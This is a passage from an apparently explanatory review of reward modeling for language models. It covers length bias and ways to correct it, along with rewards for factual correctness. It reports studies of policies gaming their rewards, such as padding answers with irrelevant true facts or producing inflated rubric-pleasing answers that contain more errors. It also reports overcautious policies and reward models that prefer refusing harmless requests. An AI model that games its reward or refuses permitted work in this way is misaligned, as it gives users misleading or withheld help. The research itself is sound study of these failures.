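The two sides disagree about how realistic the experiment was, but their results are consistent. When the reward model had access only to the argument, it could reward only plausibility, and training didn't make the policy more accurate. Accuracy rose when the reward depended on true correctness, or when the reward model and the policy both had access to the story.

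The corrected run is also evidence that rewards learned from general preferences can favor correct answers. Its reward model was trained on human preference data and, given the passage and the marked quotations, rewarded correct answers enough to raise accuracy by more than 20 points.

A question about the Great Fire falls between the two cases. A reward model has no information about an unfamiliar story that isn't in its input, but the fire's date, 1666, probably appeared many times in its pretraining text. Training on its scores could therefore make the wrong date rarer or more common, depending on whether that information affects the score more than the additional detail does.

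Rewards for correct mathematics and code don't cover such questions either. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that lack the extra reasoning training. The reasoning models' rates of false claims were 10 and 13 percentage points higher on six tests of long factual answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy, though the models in each pair may differ in other ways. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites several more studies in which reasoning models make more false claims despite being better at their tasks.

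Chen and colleagues then trained a model with a reward that included checking each claim against web search results. Its rate of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the number of factual statements in its answers rose by 23%. The real gain may be somewhat smaller, because the reward used a faster version of the checker that measured the results, and the model may have learned to satisfy that kind of checker. Still, the result shows that longer, more detailed answers need not contain more errors when the reward depends on whether the details are true.

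## Removing the length preference and its side effects

In the worked example, a long wrong answer outscores a short correct one because the reward model gives 0.35 points for length and only 0.28 for correctness. Without the points for length, the short correct answer would score higher. Researchers have tried to remove the reward for length by changing the training data, the network's design, the finished scores and the network's internal representations.

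### Discarding pairs

The simplest method is to balance the data, discarding pairs until length no longer predicts which answer won.

In the worked example, the longer answer wins 58.5% of comparisons if half of the correct answers are the longer ones. To balance the data, we keep every comparison that the shorter answer won and about 71% of those that the longer answer won. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model again gives length a weight of 0.01 and correctness a weight of 0.28. The model now ranks the answers in the right order, but its weight on correctness is no higher than before.

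Results on real data are less clear-cut. When Singhal and colleagues balanced three datasets by length, one reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, and another's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before.

### One output for length and one for quality

*ODIN* (2024), by Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues, keeps all the pairs and gives the reward model two outputs, q for quality and v for length. Training combines three goals.

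1. The sum of the two outputs has to predict the labels, so the usual loss becomes −log σ(q(chosen) + v(chosen) − q(rejected) − v(rejected)).
2. A second term, |correlation of q with length| − correlation of v with length, pushes the length signal out of q and into v. It reaches its minimum of −1 when q is uncorrelated with length and v follows it perfectly.
3. A third term penalises overlap between the weights that produce q and those that produce v. Weights of zero would satisfy this trivially, so the researchers fix their overall size.

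When they train the policy, they discard v and use q alone.

The researchers trained this model on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results look less favorable when the test pairs are split by which answer people preferred.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
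|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer (66% of pairs) | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more often than not. These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of all pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. Some of those longer answers may have been better. But a model can still score longer answers higher in most pairs when the correlation between its scores and length is near zero. One likely reason is that training measures the correlation across many prompts, not among answers to the same prompt.

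Policies trained with ODIN gave better answers at a given length. GPT-4 rated their answers above those of ordinary policies whose answers were of similar length, and eight students preferred them to answers from policies trained with a length penalty. The students' guidelines listed brevity among the criteria, but the researchers had matched the policies for average answer length.

There is little sign that removing the length preference improves factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, an ODIN policy scored 34.6%, and an ordinary policy with the same average response length scored 33.9%. The test has 817 questions, so the difference is about six questions.

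### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true score and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they score a large set of answers, plot score against length and fit a smooth curve m through the points. At each length, the fit gives most weight to answers of similar length and little weight to outliers. Then

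corrected score = r(x, y) − m(length of y)

If long and short answers in the worked example are each correct half the time, long ones average 0.49 points and short ones 0.14. The curve therefore rises by 0.35 from short to long answers, and subtracting it removes exactly the length bonus.

The method depends on the assumption that true quality is unrelated to length. Suppose the longer answer is the correct one in 80% of pairs. The averages are then 0.57 and 0.06, so the curve rises by 0.52. After the subtraction, a long answer scores 0.17 points below an equally correct short one. Huang and colleagues provide a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract when the assumption fails, but the user has to choose its value.

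Subtracting the curve raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. The largest gain, 3.11 points, came from applying a fixed length penalty before subtracting the curve. The penalty alone raised accuracy by a little over two points.

They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. With one reward model, the correction raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval test from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened its average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. The fixed penalty again did nearly as well, with a win rate of 50.0%.

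### Rewriting answers to the same length

Neither method shows whether a particular long answer was preferred because of its length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) try to determine this by asking how the reward model would have scored the same content at a different length.

Suppose the reward model compares the two answers about the Great Fire of London and prefers B, the paragraph with the wrong year. A language model rewrites each answer several times to change its length but not its meaning, for example by cutting filler or repeating a point. A classifier checks that the meaning is the same. If the reward model's preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons that use these versions, Kim and colleagues attribute the original preference to length.

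They then build two kinds of training pair. In the first, they pair A with a version of B cut to A's length, and now label A the winner. In the second, they pair an answer with a rewrite of the same length but worse content, and label the original the winner. The rewrites may remove detail or substitute different information, so some contain factual errors.

The label on the first kind of pair depends on which answer the reward model scores higher at equal length. If A scores higher because the model has learned that the fire began in 1666, the new label is correct and based on that fact, but if A scores higher because of its tone, the new pair teaches the model to reward that tone.

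According to Lamparth and colleagues, Kim's team trained a policy based on OpenLLaMA 3B with the new reward model, which raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% while making its answers shorter. The gain is large, but it comes from one small base model and has no reported margin of error. The length adjustment is also imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which a model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers.

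### Removing a direction inside the network

Before a reward model returns a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. *One Bias After Another* looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to length and removes it. The researchers used the concise and verbose correct solutions to school mathematics problems from their test of length bias. With h for the vector at the end of the network, the method is

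p = average h of verbose solutions − average h of concise solutions, scaled to length 1

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The second line removes the part of h that lies along p. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, it changes by −(p · h)(w · p), so the correction works whether the model gives a bonus or a penalty for length. Subtracting a fixed number of points per word can't correct both. But the correction also removes any other information that lies along p, including information about any extra explanation that the verbose solutions tended to contain.

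The correction narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this no worse than before, but they had set a generous margin that allowed a drop of up to five points.

Lamparth and colleagues compared this method with the fitted curve on the same five reward models. Each model picked the best of 64 answers to each question. The correlations in the table are averages of absolute values.

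| | Uncorrected | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, same chat prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with length, same mathematics problem | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen mathematics solution | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all the chat prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became slightly stronger and often changed sign. After the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter chat answers and longer mathematics solutions.

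A curve fitted to answers pooled across problems could produce this pattern. Harder mathematics problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, so the curve would slope downwards even if length made no difference among solutions to the same problem. Subtracting that curve would give longer solutions a bonus.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Three of the researchers had also worked on *One Bias After Another*, and they used the curve at its default strength. The rise in accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% comes entirely from the old DeBERTa model, since the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points. Removing the direction made AllenAI's reward model worse at choosing chat answers, and its corrected choices had a 46.2% win rate against its uncorrected ones.

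### When people want the detail

A correction that penalizes every long answer will fail when the question needs a long answer. "In what year did the Great Fire begin?" can be answered with a single number, but an answer to "Why did the fire spread so quickly?" has to cover the dry summer, the timber houses and the wind. Bu and colleagues (2025) built their method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* around this difference.

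Lamparth and colleagues summarise results from Bu's team, which found that balancing the data and using ODIN each weakened the link between score and length but lowered overall accuracy. On questions where annotators favoured the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

Their alternative also has two outputs, but it keeps the one for length and learns how much it should count for each question:

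score = q(x, y) + w(x) · v(x, y)

The weight w(x) can be large for the question about why the fire spread and close to zero for the question about the year. The team then trained policies with each reward model, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a policy trained in the usual way, judging each comparison a win, a loss or a tie.

| Reward model | Average length of answers (tokens) | Wins | Losses |
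|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – |
| Trained on balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length weighted by question | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Balancing the data clearly overcorrected, because it produced a policy whose answers were much shorter than the starting model's average of 198 tokens. ODIN's result is harder to judge, because the ODIN paper compared policies at equal length, while Bu et al. compared them after equal amounts of training. Each row also comes from a single run, as far as the reported figures show.

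Learning the weight w(x) from preference labels can reduce factual accuracy. If annotators favour long answers to history questions partly because they miss the mistakes in them, w(x) will be high for those questions, and a detailed wrong answer will keep its length bonus.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest a test to find out why a correction has made a policy worse. Developers retrain the policy several times, each time applying a different fraction of the correction. If any fraction improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful.

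Correcting for style can also make a reward model favour refusing harmless requests. Wang and colleagues reweighted training pairs to make a reward model rely less on style, and its accuracy fell by 44 points on one group of harmless requests in RM-Bench. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wang's team explained that the reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, so the retrained model favoured short refusals over helpful answers.

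### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Taking away one proxy can also leave the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and tested for it by training Llama 3.2 3B with a simple length penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The score r came from Skywork's V2 Llama reward model, the training algorithm was GRPO, and the prompts came from the public UltraFeedback collection. Each run lasted 600 training steps, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds per setting.

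Afterwards they tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which ask for short factual answers without offering options. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer matched the reference.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
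| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence. With the strongest penalty, the policy became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident, and its confidence became less useful to users for judging which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these changes.

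The proposed explanation is that dropping a hedge raises an answer's score in two ways, because reward models already score hedged answers lower and a length penalty lowers the score further for the extra words. This fits the rise in confidence, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused it.

It also explains only the smaller part of the result. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points come from lower accuracy. It is unclear why a policy that writes shorter chat answers would get fewer trivia questions right. The researchers didn't measure whether the policy declined to answer more often, although they think this is unlikely.

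The experiment is better evidence about an excessive length penalty than about a carefully estimated one. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped them at 256. A penalty of λ = 4 undid that growth, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, when answers became shorter than they had been before training. At that setting, 50 extra tokens lowered an answer's score by 4 points, and in the Bradley–Terry model a 4-point lead means winning 98% of comparisons. Human labels don't justify a preference for short answers anywhere near that strong.

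The study is also limited by its small scale, with one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the fall is very uncertain, though even the top of the interval is just below the range for ordinary training (0.53 to 0.58).

Other work offers some support. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's ratings of the answers still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policies were too cautious and refused reasonable requests. Miao's team gave examples of the excessive caution but didn't measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

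A length penalty might also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a conflict and whom other readers thought were at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't reliably change how often the policy gave in when a user challenged its answer.

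### Why a fixed test set can't show what happened

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any proxy other than the one they were correcting changed.

| True quality | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changed |
|---|---|---|
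| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Most developers evaluate a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set, even a score calculated using the true quality of every answer, can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection.

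The proof describes each answer by its length, confidence and quality, each expressed as a number. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The three numbers are independent in the test set. The proof considers four starting models that differ only in how the three numbers are related in their answers.

When the numbers follow a normal distribution, training shifts the average of each feature by

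(sum of its correlations with the rewarded features) / β

where β is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model and each feature has a correlation of 1 with itself. Dropping length from the reward therefore changes the average of every other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. With β = 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
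|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the model's longer answers are also its better ones, so removing the reward for length makes its answers worse. All four rows use the same test set, original reward and corrected reward, so any score computed from these is the same in every row.

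The word "substitution" is a little misleading for the third row, where confidence falls. The definition covers a change in either direction, including cases where the policy exploits the second proxy less than before. If length and confidence are negatively correlated, confidence rises instead, as it did in the training experiment, and the argument still works.

The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but they can still be useful. In a separate 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the resulting policy performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. The proof applies only when the test answers differ from what the starting model writes. If the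 test answers are samples from that model, developers can reweight them with the exponential formula to estimate what each reward would lead to. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy towards answers that the starting model rarely gives.

A second theorem shows that it is sufficient to measure true quality and the other proxies in answers from the two policies themselves. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but two hard problems remain. Nobody can measure true quality perfectly, so researchers have to use a substitute such as TriviaQA accuracy. A policy may also exploit a feature that nobody thought to measure.

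Lamparth and colleagues recommend either a short training run or letting the reward model pick the best of many answers, with at least two different starting models. Developers should then report at least length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. They should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, because accuracy on test pairs can't reveal a change in scale. If a correction halves every difference in score, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled and stays closer to the starting model.

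None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed showed a fully successful correction by this standard. In five, the quality of the policy's answers fell in at least one setting. Two of these five findings come from the researchers' own tests of the fitted curve and the removed direction. Twelve other works reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None measured the policy's confidence. Many of these corrections may well have worked, since the survey mostly found missing measurements rather than failures.

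### Why correctness gains no weight

Removing the reward for length can change which answer scores higher, but it doesn't increase the weight on correctness, because it adds no information about the mistakes the annotator missed. In the worked example, that weight stays at 0.28, about a tenth of what it would have been if the annotator had paid full attention.

A weight of 0.28 on correctness is enough to favor the correct answer if the two answers differ in nothing else, because training magnifies even a slight advantage. But training also magnifies the advantages that other proxies give. In Chatbot Arena, choosing the answer with a definitive stance matched 57% of votes. If a confident tone by itself won 57% of comparisons, it would be worth 0.28 points, the same as correctness in the example. A confident wrong answer would then tie with a cautious correct one once length no longer counted.

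*ODIN*'s accuracy figures fit this account. As we did for RM-Bench, we can use them to estimate two weights, one for length and one for everything else that predicts people's choices, not just correctness. The weight on length falls from 1.16 to 0.86, and the weight on everything else does not rise to compensate, going from 0.72 to 0.68.

A correction could still help a reward model that had been using length as a shortcut. Once length stops predicting the labels, the model is more likely to learn subtler features, including errors that annotators noticed. However, the correction can't recover information about errors the annotators missed.

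The degraded rewrites that Kim and colleagues use are a partial exception. When a language model inserts a false statement into an answer, the developers know the altered version is worse, so no annotator has to spot the mistake. Those pairs carry new information about correctness, although the method introduces them to control for length and mixes factual errors with other kinds of damage.

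## Making factual correctness count in the reward

Developers can raise the weight on correctness above the worked example's 0.28 only by adding information about which statements are true. They can equip annotators better, give them AI help, or replace some of their judgements with automatic checks against sources or written criteria.

### Rating correctness separately

A preference label merges everything an annotator noticed into one choice. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which began with *HelpSteer* (2023), ask for separate ratings instead. For the second dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators rate 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model then learns to predict all five ratings, and the developers decide how much each one counts. For reinforcement learning they used

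reward = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

Verbosity has no weight here. When the researchers searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, the weight for verbosity came out negative.

The ratings show little sign of a preference for length. Helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity, down from 0.26 in the first dataset, and 0.94 with correctness, up from 0.85. According to the researchers, this is because nearly all the answers were now coherent, so helpfulness depended on factual accuracy.

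The 0.94 may also be high because the same person gave both ratings. Hosking and colleagues suspected that people's general impression of a text affects how they judge its errors. An annotator who likes the paragraph about the Great Fire and doesn't check the date will probably rate it high on both scales. The correctness scale also covers completeness, so an answer loses points for leaving out necessary details. The short, correct answer about Pudding Lane could therefore get a lower correctness rating than the paragraph with the wrong year.

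Separate ratings were also not enough. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, which used the same five scales, scored 66.1% on RewardBench. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF's ordinary comparisons and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had better answers to compare and at least three annotators per answer instead of one. The researchers also discarded about half of the annotations.

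Reinforcement learning with a reward that put a large weight on rated correctness left the average answer length almost unchanged (1,514 characters before, 1,497 after), but the policy's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspect the score fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

### Experts, searches and an "unsure" box

The third dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), went back to comparisons but chose annotators differently. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. The instructions encouraged them to check claims online and prohibited AI tools. Three to five people judged each of about 40,000 pairs and wrote a short reason for each choice.

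The best reward model trained on these labels scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, against 70.1% for the previous leader. The comparison doesn't show how much of this large gain came from the annotators' searches, because the two reward models also differ in base model, prompts and annotators' qualifications. Allowing annotators to search isn't enough on its own, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to search and still missed most errors.

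Quality control can even remove the labels of annotators who noticed a factual mistake. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the three annotations that agreed most closely for each pair and dropped the outliers. Suppose five annotators judge a pair and each has a 15% chance of noticing the mistake, as in the worked example. At least one of them notices in 56% of pairs, but three or more notice in fewer than 3%. The person who looked up the date is then usually in the minority, and their label may be dropped. High agreement can therefore mean either that the annotators knew the correct answer or that they all missed the same mistake.

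An "unsure" option avoids part of this problem. *HelpSteer2* let annotators indicate, next to the correctness rating, that they were not confident, and instructed them to do so when they couldn't verify key information. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research showing that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when people may say that they don't know.

In the worked example, suppose half of the annotators who miss the mistake tick "unsure" and the developers drop their labels. Of the remaining annotators, 26% noticed the mistake. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model gives correctness a weight of 0.49 and length a weight of 0.32, so the short correct answer now scores above the long wrong one. But this works only if annotators know that they haven't checked. An annotator who never thought to question the year has no reason to tick the box. Dropping uncertain labels also removes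 the hardest questions from the training data, which may be where the policy most needs correcting.

Like searching, more time should help by making a hidden difference easier to find, which raises the attention multiplier. If extra time raised the noticing rate from 15% to 50%, the weight on correctness would rise to 0.98 and the weight on length would fall to 0.25. It is unclear how many minutes that would take, and extra time would not help someone who spent it rereading a fluent paragraph.

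### AI critics

Another way to help annotators notice more mistakes is to point the mistakes out to them. In an early test at OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) trained language models to write critiques of code from real assistant tasks. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

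The critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code. This result bears more directly on preference data because human raters had missed these errors.

The critics also invented bugs, which McAleese and colleagues warn could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the people were filtering out some of the invented ones.

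A critic's false alarms do limited damage if they are much rarer than its correct flags. Suppose a critic flags the wrong answer in 60% of the worked example's pairs, the correct answer in 10% and neither in the rest, and annotators follow its flags 95% of the time. The reward model's weight on correctness then rises from 0.28 to 1.08, and its weight on length falls from 0.35 to 0.13.

Over-reliance is more dangerous when the critic flags nothing. Annotators may then assume that the answer has already been checked, even if it contains a kind of mistake that the critic never catches. If they notice only 5% of these mistakes instead of 15%, the weight on correctness drops to 0.09, and the labels are worse than they would be without the critic. The error is systematic because annotators who use the same critic will tend to miss the same kind of mistake. A trial could measure the effect by planting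 mistakes that the critic is known to miss and comparing annotators with and without its help.

The critics were themselves trained by RLHF, so their training also depended on unreliable human preferences. The 63% preference for their critiques is another human judgement, and a reader who doesn't run the code may prefer a plausible account of a bug that doesn't exist. An annotator can check a claimed bug by running the code, but checking an objection to a historical claim requires following it to a source.

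### Rewards that check each claim

Computing the reward can also include searching for evidence. Chen and colleagues, whose model made far fewer false claims after training, based their reward on an automatic checker called VeriScore. It uses a language model to split the answer into separate claims, searches Google for each one, and uses a language model to check whether the results support it. The original checker took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a training run that scores thousands of them. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel.

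If an answer contains T claims and the search results support F of them, the obvious reward is the precision, F / T. But this rewards making few claims. Suppose the policy's claim that the fire began on Pudding Lane has a 99% chance of being supported, its claim about the east wind 95% and its count of burned houses 80%. The expected precision is 0.99 if the answer states only the first claim and 0.91 if it states all three. Training on precision alone should therefore lead the policy to state only the claim most likely to be supported, even though most readers would rather have all three.

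Training for accuracy alone can reduce the number of true facts a model states. When Chen and colleagues trained their model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. More accurate answers also tended to be shorter because the false statements were gone. When building preference pairs for DPO, they had to match the two answers' lengths to within about 10% to keep the policy from learning to write short answers. *FLAME* also found that training on accuracy preferences alone slightly reduced the number of true facts in biographies.

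Their full reward has three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before.

Suppose an answer has 29 claims, 27 of them supported, so the first term is 27/30, or 0.9. Without the detail term, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be supported. This threshold falls to 89% with λ = 0.01 and to 81% with λ = 0.1, so a higher λ encourages the policy to include less certain claims.

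The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
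| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version roughly halved the number of unsupported claims except the last, which cut it by almost a quarter. This is a much larger effect on accuracy than any of the length corrections had.

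Training on precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed here. One likely reason is the "+ 1" in the first term, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer consisting of a single true claim earns only 1/2, while one consisting of 50 true claims earns 50/51. In the example with three claims about the fire, the expected reward is now 0.50 for stating only the first and 0.69 for stating all three.

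The policy also learned to raise its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question, and the detail term made this worse. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Every sentence of this padding passes the fact-check. The judge mostly prevented it, and the researchers chose the version with precision and the judge as their main model. The gains in accuracy and detail described earlier thus came from a reward with no detail term.

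The judge is a language model that compares whole answers, so it may itself favour length or confidence, though its weight μ of 0.1 limits the effect. The claim check also has a weakness, because it counts all claims equally. In a paragraph of 20 claims about the fire, getting the year wrong lowers the first term from 0.95 to 0.90. That loss is less than half of what the policy gains by winning the judge's comparison, even if the user asked only for the year.

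The search results may also miss a true claim or repeat a popular mistake. The researchers used a different judge for the final evaluation but did not have people verify the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

Other systems combine fact-checking with further rewards. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tests each sentence of a model's reasoning against supplied evidence and adds the average result to a reward for a correct final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance. It also adds a length penalty and keeps a preference reward model for readability, so the biases of learned preferences can still affect the reward.

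### Rubrics that reward what is present

When no program can check an answer, many developers now have a language model grade it against a rubric written for that question. The usual reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for the Great Fire question has six equal criteria: the date, the bakery, the dry summer, the timber houses, the wind and the loss of St Paul's. The one-sentence answer meets two and scores 0.33. The paragraph with the wrong year meets five and scores 0.83. Adding three false claims about things outside the rubric would not lower its score.

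*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far real rubrics have this shape. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria for 500 medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rubrics and counted how many criteria its answers met before and after.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
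|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows reward the presence of something and together carry 90.2% of the weight. Some of these criteria do test correctness. For example, a criterion that requires a response to say the fire began in September 1666 gives credit only for the right date. But a rubric covers only the facts its author thought of, and a response can make errors about any others.

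Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three leading language models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

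The model that graded answers during training agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, so poor grading explains little of this. The problem was worse with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini. In that case, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end.

Over the course of training, longer answers to the same question tended to meet more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53). Answers that met more of these criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. We would expect this pattern if the policy makes more mistakes mainly because it says more. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations come from single training runs and don't prove that the rubrics' emphasis on presence caused the decline.

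Their instructions for judging without a rubric may also exaggerate the decline. They told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. That standard is reasonable, but people might have been more forgiving.

Nobody compared two answers to produce this reward, so annotators' preference for long answers can't be the direct cause of the growth. The rubric doesn't reward length itself, so repeating a sentence doesn't raise the score. But each additional claim can meet another criterion, and it barely lowers the score if it is irrelevant or false.

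### Making errors cost something

One fix is to mark some criteria as essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the date is essential, the reward for the paragraph about the fire falls from 0.83 to zero, and adding detail about the wind can't raise it. This method protects only the facts that someone has marked as essential.

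A more general repair is to charge for every bad sentence. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers, and add a measure of precision:

precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct / all sentences

reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A language model grades both properties. To decide whether a sentence is necessary, it finds the sentences that address each criterion. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among those sentences, so if four sentences all describe the wind, each gets a quarter. Sentences with too little total credit count as unnecessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. When the reward was an ordinary average instead, the policy lost much of its coverage for a small gain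 in precision.

They trained the same Qwen model on RubricHub's medical questions. They used GPT-5.4 to measure the results, including how often it rated each policy's answers above the original model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric score only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
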